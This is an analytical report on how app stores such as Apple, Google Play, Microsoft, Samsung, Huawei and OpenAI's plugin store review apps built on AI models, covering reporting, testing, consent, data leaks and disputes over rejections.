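Suppose the model in a tutoring app insults a pupil. The pupil taps a flag beside the answer, and the app sends a report to the tutoring company. Google says apps "must" contain this reporting feature, but only that developers "should" use the reports to inform filtering and moderation. It sets no deadline, and doesn't require the company to answer the pupil, keep a record or tell the model provider. The company might add a filter or rewrite its instructions to the model. If the problem is in the model itself, the company can only work around it, ask the provider to fix it or switch to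 another model.

Google does not appear to see these in-app reports. Its policy directs them "to developers", and neither the policy nor the accompanying explanation provides for copies to Google, statistics or an audit of how developers respond. *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, 2026), a post by a senior director of trust and safety at Google, describes two sources of information that don't depend on the reports. Google repeatedly tests apps after they are in the store, and specialist organizations alert it to abuse through a dedicated programme. A reviewer can easily confirm that a report button exists, but Google's published rules give developers no reason to expect a check on whether anyone reads the reports. This fits the explanation that review moves responsibility onto developers.

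The reporting button is most useful when the user dislikes the output. A pupil who asks an image app for a fake nude of a classmate, and gets one, has no reason to report it, and the classmate may never have installed the app. Aquino recommends that developers monitor failed attempts to misuse the app and adjust their safeguards, which could catch the request even if nobody complained. But developers don't have to follow this advice, and doing so means inspecting what users type, which they must reconcile with their privacy promises.

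### Is Google's testing guidance binding?

Google announced the policy in October 2023. In *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive content*, Li called it Google Play's first standalone policy for generative AI and reported that it would take effect early in 2024. Google modelled the reporting requirement on the one it already had for apps with user-generated content.

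In June 2024, Google published guidance on testing in *Enabling safe AI experiences on Google Play*. Sharma (2024) told developers that they were accountable for the experience in their apps and needed to understand the models they used, and urged them to test across a range of situations, including prompts designed to manipulate the model. Google only recommended that developers "start documenting this testing", in case it asked to see the results in future. The technology site 9to5Google also described this as a recommendation, in *Google Play recommends devs document their gen AI app testing*.

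The policy has hardly changed since, and Google has made its more important changes elsewhere. The May 2024 text had the same two duties, and the main visible addition by April 2026 was a sentence pointing developers to advice on best practices.

In a 2026 notice to developers, Google said that its rules on user data, including those on disclosure, consent and limits on use, also apply when an app shares data with an outside AI service built into it. Google listed this as a clarification and said its enforcement would stay the same. Apple had specifically named third-party AI the previous November and required apps to get users' explicit permission before sharing personal data with it. Google's notice doesn't specify what form consent should take, so a company that publishes in both stores would be sensible to use the permission screen it builds for Apple in its Android app too.

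Google has also tightened its rules on minors, but its summaries of the changes don't mention AI companions, which Apple now asks about in its age-rating questions. Google's *Policy announcement* (2025), dated 30 October, introduced a policy requiring dating and gambling apps to use Google's tools to block minors. The 2026 notice added requirements for anonymous and random chat apps, and clarified that Google does not allow unrated apps.

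The testing guidance became firmer in August 2026, when Aquino wrote that Google was "reiterating our enhanced requirements" for generative AI apps. Developers are to give reviewers accounts with access to every AI feature, including paid and region-limited ones. Google also wants them to keep records of the safety prompts and unusual cases they tested, such as proof that the model refuses to undress someone in a photograph. It advises them to add their own checks on the model's inputs and outputs rather than rely only on the model's own safety filters.

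Most of this reads as advice, despite the word "requirements". Aquino lists it under best practices, and the stated reason for having records ready is to avoid delays in review. The policy doesn't separately require developers to test a model, and Google has not said that missing records would by themselves be a violation. But an app that generates prohibited images breaks the policy whether or not its developer tested it, and Google can take longer to review an app while it asks questions. The risk of delay may push a small company waiting to launch to follow the advice almost as strongly as a rule would.

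The records Google emphasizes are also narrow, covering sexual images and deepfakes but not the accuracy of a tutor's explanations. Google's repeated tests are better evidence that review prevents harm, because Google examines what apps produce and not only their paperwork. But Aquino describes these tests as checks for nonconsensual intimate imagery too, and doesn't mention comparable tests for other harms.

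### What do the smaller stores ask?

Microsoft asks about AI most directly. According to its *Product declarations for MSIX apps*, a guide to submitting one common type of Windows app, developers must declare whether their app uses AI to create new content. They must do so whether the model is built into the app, reached over the internet or supplied by another company, so the requirement clearly covers wrapper apps. The declaration doesn't cover which model the app uses or how the developer tested it.

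Microsoft also added a policy on live generative AI, numbered 11.16, in version 7.19 of its store rules. Microsoft's summary describes the aim as "transparency" about how apps deploy the technology and "the nature of their output". Neowin's *Microsoft Store policies updated with new rules on generative AI, child safety, and more* interpreted this as requiring developers to clarify that their models do not produce harmful content. Microsoft's summary doesn't go that far, since a developer can be open about what a model produces without guaranteeing that it is harmless. Version 7.19 also requires products aimed at children to have safeguards against exploitation, bullying and inappropriate content.

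Microsoft's older rules already suited wrapper apps in some respects. The edition that took effect in November 2023 required opt-in consent before an app passed personal information to an outside service (Microsoft, 2023). Developers had to explain how the recipient would use the information and let customers withdraw consent later, but they had to disclose only the types of recipient. Apple first named third-party AI two years later. Microsoft also made developers "solely responsible" for product safety testing, under a general security rule that wasn't written particularly with language models in mind.

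As of January 2026, Samsung's Galaxy Store distribution guide has no AI rule, but some of its general rules fit AI apps fairly well. An app that presents medical information must warn users that the information could be inaccurate, which suits a health chatbot better than Apple's demand for validated measurements. An app's privacy policy must list the third parties that receive user data and the types of data shared with each, so the tutoring company would have to list its model provider.

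Samsung's rules on other people's material could cause more trouble. A developer must have permission to use legally protected names, photographs and likenesses, keep evidence of that permission, and give Samsung a copy. Samsung probably had apps full of celebrity pictures in mind. The developer of an image generator would find it nearly impossible to comply, because they can't know in advance whose face a user will request.

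Amazon's general content policy, last updated on 18 March 2026, has no AI rule either. Amazon requires apps with user-generated content to have a filter, a way to report and remove offensive material, and an age verification system, which goes beyond what Samsung requires of such apps. It is unclear whether a private conversation with a model counts as user-generated content, as it was with Apple before October 2026. Either way, Amazon's ban on apps with "the potential to infringe" a person's privacy or publicity rights is broad enough to cover a deepfake app. But Amazon stopped accepting new apps for Android phones in February 2025, so these rules now matter mostly for its own devices.

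In the November 2026 edition of its AppGallery review guidelines, Huawei says that an app should not help users generate misleading text, images or videos, such as fake seals and identity information. The rule doesn't mention AI and would also apply to an ordinary photo editor. Read literally, it is very broad, since almost any writing tool can help someone mislead. Huawei's instructions for submitting apps for HarmonyOS, its own operating system, also include a step called "Configuring AI Function Declaration", and its review guidance has a page on labelling AI-generated content.

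Huawei asks developers of certain apps to upload a security assessment report, citing China's measures on generative AI services. Of the smaller stores' rules described here, this comes closest to requiring outside evidence of safety, but the requirement comes from the Chinese government rather than from Huawei.

### What if the store owner also runs the model?

OpenAI began accepting outside apps for ChatGPT on 17 December 2025, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI now accepting ChatGPT app submissions from third-party devs* reported. It reviews these apps, which it now calls plugins, before listing them. They reverse the usual wrapper app arrangement because the developer supplies a service and the store owner supplies the model.

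Suppose the tutoring company offers its exercises this way, and a pupil asks ChatGPT for algebra practice. ChatGPT reads the descriptions of the available tools, chooses the company's exercise tool, and sends the topic and level to the company's server. The server returns questions, which ChatGPT presents to the pupil. The company doesn't choose the model, and OpenAI doesn't run the company's server.

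The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* requires plugins to comply with OpenAI's usage policies and be suitable for users aged 13 to 17. Plugins may not explicitly target children under 13, so the company couldn't offer one for all its pupils, who are 11 to 15. OpenAI says it will support adult content only once it has suitable age verification and controls.

OpenAI's data rules are more detailed than the other stores' rules on AI. A plugin may request only the information it needs for the task, and may not ask for the whole conversation or try to reconstruct it. Developers may not collect payment card details, protected health information, government identity numbers or passwords. The tutor could receive "quadratic equations, beginner", but not the pupil's whole conversation with ChatGPT. If it kept a record of the pupil's mistakes, it would need to disclose that, keep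 the record narrow and give the pupil meaningful control over it.

Some of the rules exist because a model, rather than a person, reads the plugin's description. A developer may not name a tool "pick_me" or "best", or write instructions that make ChatGPT favour it over a competitor's. Each tool also needs labels stating whether it only reads information, whether it could do something destructive, and whether it can reach public or open-ended destinations. ChatGPT's safeguards use these labels, but OpenAI warns that they don't replace the developer's own permission checks or human confirmation of irreversible actions. Developers must therefore guard against mistakes by OpenAI's own model, such as misinterpreting a request and calling a tool that deletes a pupil's work. Apple and Google similarly hold developers responsible for mistakes by a provider's model.

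OpenAI tells developers to test their plugins across a wide range of scenarios, and requires a demo account for any plugin that needs a login. It also forbids hiding operations behind a general-purpose tool, so that reviewers can examine each one separately. Results "should be accurate and relevant to user input", which is closer to a standard of accuracy than anything in Google's AI policy. This rule covers what the plugin returns, but not what ChatGPT then tells the pupil. Developers must provide a support contact, but OpenAI doesn't ask them to add a report button.

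Commercial considerations are easier to see in OpenAI's plugin rules. OpenAI wants plugins to do things its products can't, so a plugin that only explained fractions would have little chance of approval. Developers can't use a plugin to sell subscriptions or other digital goods, show advertisements, or offer a worse version of what's on their own website. Some of these rules also spare users from clutter and pressure to buy. The rule on built-in functions is harder to explain as protection from harm, because a second tool for explaining fractions wouldn't endanger anyone.

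### How do the stores compare?

The table covers the rules most relevant to an app built on a model. Apple's row reflects the October 2026 revision, and "2023" marks rules from Microsoft's older edition.

| Store | Data disclosure | Content duties | User reporting | Required testing | Age limits | Stated responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Disclosure and explicit permission before sharing personal data with third-party AI | Filter objectionable material; no pornography | Report mechanism and timely response | Bugs and stability, not model safety | Honest age rating; no general minimum for AI apps | Developer, including for other companies' code |
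| Google | User Data rules cover third-party AI | Prevent prohibited AI output | In-app reports to the developer | Model testing strongly advised; records may speed review | Rating required; dating and gambling apps must block minors | Developer, for preventing offensive output |
| Microsoft | Opt-in consent before sharing with outside services (2023) | Declare generative AI; transparency about output | None in the AI declaration | Safety testing left to the developer (2023) | Safeguards in products aimed at children | Developer "solely", for safety testing (2023) |
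| Samsung | List third parties and the data shared; obtain consent | No AI rule; general content bans | Reports to the developer, for user-generated content | No model testing | Appropriate age rating | Developer, for permission to use protected material |
| Amazon | Covered by a separate privacy policy | No AI rule in the general policy; "family-friendly" content | Report and removal mechanism, for user-generated content | None in the general policy | Age verification, for user-generated content | Developer, for checking that the app is legal |
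| Huawei | Privacy statement | No help with generating misleading content | None in the rules on app functions | Security assessment report for certain apps | Rating under Huawei's standard | Developer, for ensuring that functions comply |
| OpenAI | Privacy policy with categories of recipients; minimal collection | Follow usage policies; suit a general audience | Support contact, no report button | Thorough testing of the plugin, not of ChatGPT | No targeting of children under 13 | Developer, for continuing compliance |

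## What can a reviewer check when the model runs on a remote server?

A reviewer can inspect the part of a wrapper app that runs on the phone, but can test the part that runs on a server only by using it. In the homework tutor, the phone runs the camera, the screens and the code that sends a pupil's question to the server. The model on the server writes the explanation, and the reviewer sees only its answers to the questions they think to ask.

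Besides scanning for malware, Apple has people check that the description and screenshots are accurate and that an app doesn't request sensitive data unnecessarily. These checks work as well on a wrapper app as on any other. A reviewer can confirm that the tutor asks for the camera but not the pupil's contacts, and that a permission screen appears before the first question. The rest of the tutor is much harder to examine:

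| Part of the tutor | What a reviewer can learn | Can it change without a new submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Code and permissions on the phone | Most of what they do, from scans and use | No, except for features the server can switch on |
| Listing and age rating | Everything the company states | Not normally |
| The model's answers | Only the answers to the reviewer's own prompts | Yes |
| The company's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) | What the company chooses to reveal | Yes |
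| Filters on questions and answers | A rough idea, from what the app refuses | Yes |
| Model and version | What the company chooses to reveal | Yes |
| Stored conversations | What the privacy policy states, and sometimes whether outsiders can get in | Yes |

Better software only partly solves the problem. *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (2026), a survey of app analysis tools, explains that tools built for predictable code have difficulty tracking data through AI components, which can respond differently to the same input.

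In *App Store* (2025), a risk assessment that EU law requires, Apple writes that it "cannot monitor" defamatory or offensive material inside apps and relies on developers to let users report it. "Cannot" is too strong for AI apps, since Google repeatedly tests listed ones for nonconsensual intimate imagery. Still, Apple's position fits the explanation that review moves responsibility onto developers.

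### Why can the app change after approval?

Apple approves the file that a developer uploads. The tutoring app's file contains the address of the company's server and code that sends questions there and displays whatever comes back. If the company deletes its instruction telling the model not to write whole essays, the server starts returning essays, and every installed copy of the app displays them. The code on the phone hasn't changed, so the company has nothing to submit for review. It can switch to a cheaper model, remove a filter or keep conversations for longer in the same way.

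The model provider can also change the answers by updating its filters or replacing the model, so the tutor might refuse a request in March and grant it in June. A developer can often stay on a particular version of the model, but only until the provider retires it.

Developers can also change non-AI apps remotely. In August 2020, Epic Games used a "hotfix" to let *Fortnite* players pay it directly instead of through Apple, and Apple banned Epic from the App Store for it, Courthouse News reported. But every player who opens the payment screen can see a new payment option, while a change to the tutor's instructions might affect one answer in a thousand.

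A dishonest developer can give reviewers a different model from the one users get. Apple asks for a demo account, so the developer can set the server to apply stricter instructions to that account, which leaves no trace in the app's code. Reviewers could make this harder by also testing from ordinary accounts that the developer can't identify.

### How many prompts would a reviewer need?

Suppose the tutor gives harmful answers to one in 1,000 questions, and a reviewer tries 50 of pupils' questions at random. Each has a 0.999 chance of getting a harmless answer. If the results are independent, the chance that all 50 answers are harmless is 0.999^50, or about 95.1%, so the reviewer has only a 4.9% chance of finding the problem. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to try about 3,000 questions.

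The same calculation for other failure rates gives:

| Share of prompts that draw a harmful answer | Chance that 50 prompts reveal it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Almost 100% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 39.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 29,956 |

A short test is thus good at catching an app that readily does something harmful, provided the developer isn't hiding it from reviewers, but poor at catching an ordinary chatbot that occasionally fails. A reviewer who sees 50 harmless answers can be 95% confident only that the rate of harmful answers is below about 6%. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 100 harmful answers a day if pupils sent 100,000 questions daily.

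Targeted testing makes a reviewer much more likely to find a failure. Suppose one question in 100 concerns self-harm and the model mishandles a tenth of those, which still makes one harmful answer per 1,000 questions. A reviewer who asks 50 questions about self-harm has a 99.5% chance of finding the failure. But the reviewer has to know which subject to test. If the reviewer divides the 50 questions equally among ten risky subjects, the chance of catching this failure drops to 41%, and the reviewer misses any failure in an eleventh subject.

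Real prompts also aren't independent. If a reviewer asks ten questions in five wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, the 50 prompts amount to ten tests. The chance of finding a one-in-1,000 failure then falls from 4.9% to 1%. A model may also give an answer after 20 messages that it would refuse to give after one. Users who want a harmful answer deliberately try different approaches until one works, then reuse it and perhaps share it with others.

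### How much time do reviewers have?

Running 3,000 prompts at ten seconds each would take more than eight hours, but Apple's reviewers have only a few minutes per submission. Apple says on its website that nearly 500 experts review over 130,000 apps a week. In *The Mythical App Store Reviewer Month* (2026), an app developer calculated that this leaves less than ten minutes per submission, even if reviewers work 40 hours a week with no breaks, meetings or holidays. Apple's 9.1 million submissions in 2025 come to about 175,000 a week, which would leave the same 500 people less than seven minutes for each one.

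The older figures on App Store review come from Epic's lawsuit against Apple. In its proposed findings for the trial, Apple (2021) described "close to 500" employees involved in manual review. Apple may have hired more reviewers since, but it hasn't published a newer number. 9to5Mac's *App Store review process has over 500 human experts* reported testimony that Apple received 4,808,685 submissions in 2019 and rejected 36% of them. By 2025, submissions had grown by 89% and the rejection rate had fallen to 23%. The lower rate could reflect better apps, better advice to developers or less thorough review, but it isn't possible to tell which from Apple's totals.

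Individual reviews can also differ greatly from the average. A small bug fix needs little attention, while Apple told the court that it forms specialist teams for particular problems. Apple maintains that review has "seamlessly scaled" to handle the surge in submissions that AI coding tools have caused, but some developers disagree. In *Serious Quest*, a developer asked on Apple's forum whether others had also waited more than a month for a review, and Apple replied that it was investigating. In *What is happening with the Apple App Review process?*, another complained of waiting weeks for a single question and suspected that reviewers never opened the notes, where a developer would explain an AI feature. Developers with quick approvals have little reason to post, so these complaints don't show how common long waits are.

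Staff time doesn't have to limit how many outputs a reviewer tests. Software can send thousands of prompts to an app, and another model can pick out the worrying answers for a person to read. Apple already uses AI in review but doesn't mention using it to question chatbots.

Google relies more openly on automation. It says it runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and rechecks apps after publication. In 2025 it added its latest generative AI models to the review process to help human reviewers find complex malicious patterns faster. But it doesn't say how many of the checks examine what an AI feature produces. Its yearly safety summary leaves out the number of submissions and reviewers, so nobody can use it to calculate a rejection rate or the time spent per app. The number of apps Google blocked fell from 2.36 million in 2024 to 1.75 million in 2025, according to heise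 online's *Google*. Google attributes the drop to preventive measures that discourage bad submissions, but weaker detection would also lower the number, and nobody can rule that out from the published figures.

Apple's reporting may improve somewhat. Apple (2026) agreed to report annually on App Review as part of commitments to the UK's competition regulator that took effect on 1 April 2026.

### What do Apple's safety figures measure?

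Apple's 151,159 safety rejections in 2025 don't show how many dangerous apps it stopped, because Apple counts submissions and a developer may submit the same app several times. A submission can also break several rules, which is why the rejections listed by section add up to about 2.7 million although Apple rejected 2.1 million submissions. The safety section covers problems as different as pornography, missing moderation tools and weak data security. Some of the rejected apps will have entered the store after their developers fixed the fault, which is a success if the fix worked.

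The 193,035 terminated accounts are even less informative about AI. Apple closed nearly all of them for fraud but removed fewer than half as many apps for fraud that year, so many of the accounts probably had no app in the store when Apple closed them. Apple (2025) reported about 146,000 terminations in 2024, but the increase since then could reflect more fraud, better detection or both.

These figures measure how much enforcement Apple does. Judging how well review works also requires knowing how many harmful apps Apple approved. An independent test of a random sample of listed apps could estimate that number, but Apple's report includes no such test and doesn't count AI apps separately.

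### Could reviewers have caught the 2026 data leaks?

Leaks from developers' servers partly test app review, because reviewers don't normally see those servers. The best-documented case is Chat & Ask AI, a wrapper app that lets users choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported that a security researcher had gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The developer had misconfigured Firebase, a Google service for storing app data, so almost anyone could register as an "authenticated" user and reach the data. The database held users' complete chat histories, some of them about suicide, and the model each person had used. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (February 2026) also noted that the app was popular in both Apple's and Google's stores.

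Other apps had similar problems. 9to5Mac's *Firehound is a huge repository of App Store apps exposing data* described Firehound, a catalogue by the security lab CovertLabs that listed 198 iPhone apps, most of them related to AI. The researchers could freely download user data from the listed apps, according to heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps*. Cult of Mac reported that 196 of the 198 were actively leaking, and that Firehound attributed 406 million records from 18 million users to Chat & Ask AI. Those numbers differ from 404 Media's, perhaps because a record isn't the same as a message. Both sets seem to come from the same researcher, so neither independently confirms the other, although 404 Media also saw emails that supported the account.

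A reviewer using Chat & Ask AI would have noticed nothing wrong, because an exposed database doesn't change what appears on the screen. But the researcher found the fault without the developer's help. A store could do the same by creating an ordinary account and checking whether that account can read other people's data. Apple or Google would need permission to probe developers' servers and could get it through their developer agreements. They would also have to repeat the test, since a developer can change the database settings after approval.

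Apple's guidelines already required "appropriate security measures" (1.6) when Apple submitted them to the court in 2021, but either Apple didn't check these databases or its checks missed the fault. This is stronger evidence against the explanation that review prevents harm than missing a one-in-1,000 answer would be, because software can easily test for an open database and the fault exposed millions of people. However, CovertLabs went looking for leaking apps, so its catalogue can't show what share of AI apps leak or how many leaking apps Apple had already rejected.

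### Do privacy labels match what apps do?

Developers fill in the stores' privacy labels themselves, but researchers can check a label by running the app and recording what data leaves the phone. *Lalaine* (2022) was the first study to do this systematically for Apple's labels, and it covered 5,102 iPhone apps. Since outside researchers can do this for thousands of apps, Apple presumably can too.

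Later studies found many errors in the labels. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) tested apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset and found 1,127 cases in which an app collected a type of data that its label didn't mention. In another 658 cases, across 64 apps, the label wrongly stated that the app did not collect the data. The undeclared data was most often diagnostic data, usage information or device identifiers, which is less alarming than a leaked conversation. *AVP-Inspect* found significantly fewer direct contradictions for data that apps collected themselves than for data that outside companies' code collected, so some developers may not know what the code they include does.

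Google's labels seem no more reliable. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites earlier research which found that 81% of nearly 5,000 Android apps misrepresented their data practices, and that 60% of apps available in both stores declared different practices in each. Some of those differences may be accurate, because the iPhone and Android versions of an app can differ. Together with the 40% non-compliance that Kesler and colleagues found for device identifiers, these results suggest that the stores often publish developers' statements without effectively verifying them. None of the figures is specific to AI apps.

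*Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) and *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) instead compare labels with privacy policies. This is easier to do at scale and exposes contradictions, but it can't detect a false statement that a developer makes in both places.

Recording a wrapper app's traffic on the phone shows where the phone sends data, but not where the data goes next. For a tutoring app, the recording would show a photographed worksheet going to the tutoring company, but not the company's server forwarding it to a model provider. If the app contacted the provider directly, a tester could see the destination. Apple's rule on disclosing third-party AI is therefore easiest to check in apps that bypass the developer's server, and a developer could conceal the provider by routing requests through its own server. A reviewer can also check an app's permissions. Part of *On the Security and Privacy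 of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) compares the permissions that health chatbots on Google Play request with their privacy policies. A permission can show that a chatbot is able to use the microphone, but not which companies receive what the patient said.

### What does the model provider already catch?

The large commercial providers have their own usage policies, which typically prohibit sexual content involving children, help with serious crimes and many forms of deception. They train their models to refuse such requests, and many also run separate filters over questions and answers. Because each request carries the developer's key, a provider can look for patterns across an app's traffic and cut off a developer who breaks the policy. The provider also receives the system prompt and every message sent to its model, which the store ordinarily doesn't see.

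When a reviewer tests a wrapper app and finds nothing harmful, the provider may therefore deserve much of the credit. A short review adds less as the provider's filter improves. Suppose a model would give a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, and the filter stops nine out of ten of those answers, so one prompt in 1,000 still gets a harmful answer. A reviewer who tries 50 prompts would have a 39.5% chance of seeing a harmful answer without the filter, but only a 4.9% chance with it.

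To isolate the store's contribution, a researcher could send the same prompts to the model directly and through a sample of approved apps. If the approved apps gave fewer harmful answers, either their developers' precautions or the store's requirements could be responsible. Comparing the approved apps with similar apps that never went through review, such as websites built on the same model, would help to separate the two. The totals that Apple and Google publish don't allow this comparison.

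The store's contribution is clearer for things the model provider doesn't normally see, such as the app's listing, its age rating, the permissions it requests on the phone and the price of its subscription. heise online notes that some AI apps in Apple's store have drawn criticism for expensive subscriptions to services that users could get much more cheaply from ChatGPT and similar products. A reviewer can check whether such an app states its price clearly, which no filter on the model's answers would do. Neither the provider nor the reviewer sees how the developer stores conversations, and the Chat & Ask AI leak involved that storage.

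A developer can download an open-weight model, one whose files are public, and run it on a rented server without any filter. No model provider then monitors the traffic or can cut off access, so the store may be the only outside company checking what the app does. A reviewer with limited testing time would do best to start with these apps, but Apple doesn't require developers to say which model they use.

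## Why are AI apps rejected, and can developers contest the decision?

No app store publishes how many apps it rejects for reasons connected with AI. Apple counts rejections by section of its guidelines, so an app without a consent screen for AI goes into the same "Legal" total as one that uses a stolen trademark. Individual cases become known through press reports, lawsuits and posts on Apple's developer forum. Apple has rejected updates to well-known products, including xAI's chatbot Grok and the app builders Replit and Vibecode, but most of the developers who describe their rejections in detail are small. Developers whose apps pass review rarely write about it, so the known cases show which reasons Apple gives but not how often.

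Most of these accounts also rely on the developer's word. In *Retraction*, Gruber (2026) withdrew an article that had mocked Apple for rejecting an astronomy app as astrology. The developer had told Gruber that the app had no horoscopes or tarot, and had raised no objection to a draft of the article. The rejected app was devoted to astrology and had a "Tarot card of the day". It wasn't an AI app, but AI developers have the same reasons to leave out awkward details, and Apple seldom gives its side in public.

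### BlueMail and the age rating

A dispute over an AI feature began in early 2023, when Blix submitted an update to its email app, BlueMail, that used OpenAI's technology to draft emails from a user's earlier messages and calendar. Apple's reviewers worried that the feature could produce content unsuitable for children. They asked Blix either to raise the app's age rating from 4+ to 17+ or to add content filtering, according to MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older* (2023).

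Ben Volach, a co-founder of Blix, answered that the update already included content moderation. Gulf News' *Apple gives nod to ChatGPT-driven app amid concerns* reported that he also wanted Apple to make any new policy on ChatGPT public. Apple had no written rule on AI at the time, so a developer couldn't have known in advance that a drafting tool might change an app's age rating.

Apple approved the update within days of the first press report, after Blix assured it that the moderation was in place, according to ThePrint's *Apple okays ChatGPT-powered app after assurance of content moderation*. Neither outlet mentions a test of the filter. If Apple relied on the assurance alone, the case fits the explanation that review shifts responsibility to developers. The publicity may also have helped, and Blix had reason to seek it. 9to5Mac noted that Blix had lost a patent suit against Apple and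 helped found a group that campaigns against Apple's commission.

### Rejections over data sent to an AI company

Developers can read Apple's current rule on sharing personal data with third-party AI (5.1.2(i)) before they submit an app, but they still disagree with reviewers about what satisfies it. In *iOS App Review*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the developers of the app Tenkobo describe repeated rejections over a feature that sends data to Google's Gemini. In its notice, Apple told them to "disclose what data will be sent", name the recipient, and "obtain the user's permission" before sending it.

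Apple also repeated its requirements for the privacy policy. Another developer posted an almost identical notice in *My App Review Rejection*. In it, Apple added that putting the information only in the terms of service or privacy policy "is not sufficient". The notices therefore establish that the developer has to name the AI company and has to do so in the app itself, two points that the published guideline leaves to interpretation.

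Tenkobo's developers made substantial changes between rejections. They listed all the data the app collected and asked for separate consent to the AI feature. They also stored each user's choice on their server and used it to determine whether to send anything to Gemini, but Apple rejected the app again for the same reason. The developers sent pictures and, after the latest rejection, a video of the disclosures they had already added. They asked for a more specific reason and a meeting, and warned that the company could go bankrupt. An Apple engineer directed them to another thread they had started.

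The reviewer may never have reached the consent screen, because the AI feature was a paid add-on, or the screen may have lacked something the developers thought was there. A screenshot of what the reviewer saw would have shown which happened, but the notice the developers quoted described only the rule.

Apple's notice says that the app "appears to share" data with an AI service, wording that also reflects how little a reviewer can see. If the app doesn't share data, Apple asks the developer to reply and confirm this in the information for reviewers. This lets developers correct a mistake, but one whose server hides the transfer can falsely give the same answer.

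### Does the consent screen protect users?

A consent screen helps users only if they can act on the information. Suppose the homework tutor shows a pupil a notice that questions and photos will go to OpenAI, with the choices "Allow" and "Don't allow". A pupil who didn't know this can now crop a name out of a photo before sending it. But the tutor can't explain anything without the model, so a pupil who refuses gets no help, and most will probably tap "Allow".

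Users who refuse permission lose much less in Tenkobo, where most of the feature's basic functions work on the device. If the server works as the developers describe, refusing also keeps the user's data from reaching Gemini. Apple rejected this design, although it protects users better than a bare permission screen would.

Apple's guidelines contain the elements of a meaningful choice, since developers must give users an easy way to withdraw consent (5.1.1(ii)) and, where possible, an alternative if they refuse (5.1.1(iv)). The two rejection notices mention neither. A developer could satisfy the notices with a screen that explains the transfer clearly and then blocks anyone who refuses. If an app can't work without its model, the consent requirement does little more than inform users and record their agreement. That record helps the developer if a user complains later, and it lets Apple point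 to a promise the developer made.

### From repeated rejections to termination

Developers of companion and photo apps have faced harsher penalties. Apple has often relied on section 3.2(f) of its developer agreement, which it cites for "dishonest or fraudulent activity".

| App | Problem or accusation described | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket Love, a roleplay chat app | "Overtly sexual" content, then a 3.2(f) notice | Account terminated; three other games lost |
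| PhotoMagic, a photo editor | Repeated violations in an attempt to evade review | Termination pending when the developers posted |
| DreamGF, a companion app | "Compliance issues", not described further | Account terminated; other AI apps lost |
| Botify AI and Photify AI, a companion app and an image app | "Dishonest or fraudulent activity" | Both apps removed; the developer sued |

In *3.2(f) triggered*, Pocket Love's developer describes submitting the app about 15 times over a few months. The developer changed the images, voice recordings, menus and unlockable content, and raised the age rating to 18+. Apple's reviewers kept calling the app overtly sexual without identifying the offending parts. On a call, a policy expert said only that it was "a bit too inappropriate for the App Store". The developer says the app showed lingerie but no nudity, and was tamer than similar games in the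 store.

Apple also asked to see everything that users could unlock. The developer submitted a version with all of it unlocked and sent screenshots, but then received the termination notice. Apple rejected every appeal. The developer admits they may have left out a couple of screenshots earlier, which Apple may have regarded as concealment. The developer suspected instead that software had flagged the account for its number of submissions, but offered no evidence.

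Another forum user defended Apple with the analogy of a developer who covers a revealing picture with see-through material and makes it 1% more opaque after each rejection. Apple has good reason to discourage repeated attempts. If each review independently has an 80% chance of catching a violation, a developer who submits the same app 15 times has a 1 − 0.8^15, or about 96%, chance of getting it through at least once. A forum user replying to *Pending Termination Notice* similarly suggested that reviewers who see a long list of rejections may think the developer is hoping to succeed by chance.

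But an honest developer who has to guess what vague feedback means will also collect rejections. If reviewers identified the offending picture, they could more easily tell honest developers from dishonest ones, because an honest developer would remove it. Apple's guidelines don't specify how many rejections put an account at risk. In *15-year account flagged for termination over one unreleased app*, a developer reported receiving a termination notice after only four or five.

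PhotoMagic's case suggests the threat of termination can make an app safer. In *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, the app's developers denied deliberately evading review but admitted their moderation had been inadequate. They had let users upload templates for generating images, including images of people kissing or hugging. After Apple's notice of 25 January 2026, they blocked those words and "nude", filtered out public figures and added a way to report content. They also stopped using Grok and moved all image generation to Gemini. Apple normally has no direct say in which model a developer uses, but its threat seems to have influenced this choice.

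The developers also planned to remove user-made templates and watermark every image, but they couldn't release those changes until Apple lifted its restrictions on their submissions. Apple may therefore have delayed some of the improvements it wanted. Its moderation rule already required a filter and a way to report content, so checking for these earlier might have avoided the dispute.

In *Our App Store Rejection Appeal*, Chuck writes as the founder of Mavtao, a ten-person company. He says Apple suggested in an online meeting that Mavtao revise its app DreamGF and resubmit it. Mavtao did so, and Apple then closed its whole account, which also held a song maker and a note-taking app. Chuck accepted the loss of DreamGF but not of the other apps, which he says complied with the rules. Apple could answer that a developer who breaks the rules in one app may do so in another, but Chuck's post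 doesn't describe the original fault, so readers can't judge whether the penalty was proportionate.

Ex-Human, the developer of Botify AI and Photify AI, sued Apple over the removal of its apps from the App Store. The company alleges that Apple did not identify any transaction, user activity or app behaviour that led to the removals, and that Apple withheld $500,000 in revenue, according to 9to5Mac's *Developer behind controversial AI apps sues Apple over App Store takedowns* (2026). iClarified's *Apple Sued by AI Startup Over App Store Ban* (2026) reports that, according to Ex-Human, Apple also denied several appeals without clarifying its decision.

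Both apps had already attracted criticism over possible harm. MIT Technology Review had found Botify chatbots that posed as underage celebrities and held sexually charged conversations. Photify reportedly let users create pictures of real people in revealing clothes without their consent. Ex-Human points out that both apps remained in good standing on Google Play, but that doesn't show they were harmless.

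Ex-Human argues that Apple removed Photify to help Image Playground, Apple's image generator. That would support the explanation that review protects the store owner's business, but Apple also removed Botify, a chat service that doesn't directly compete with Image Playground. Together, the two apps brought in about $430,000 a month, and Apple's business team had called Ex-Human a "high-growth developer". The known complaints about sexual content are a simpler explanation for the removals, although Apple reportedly cited fraud.

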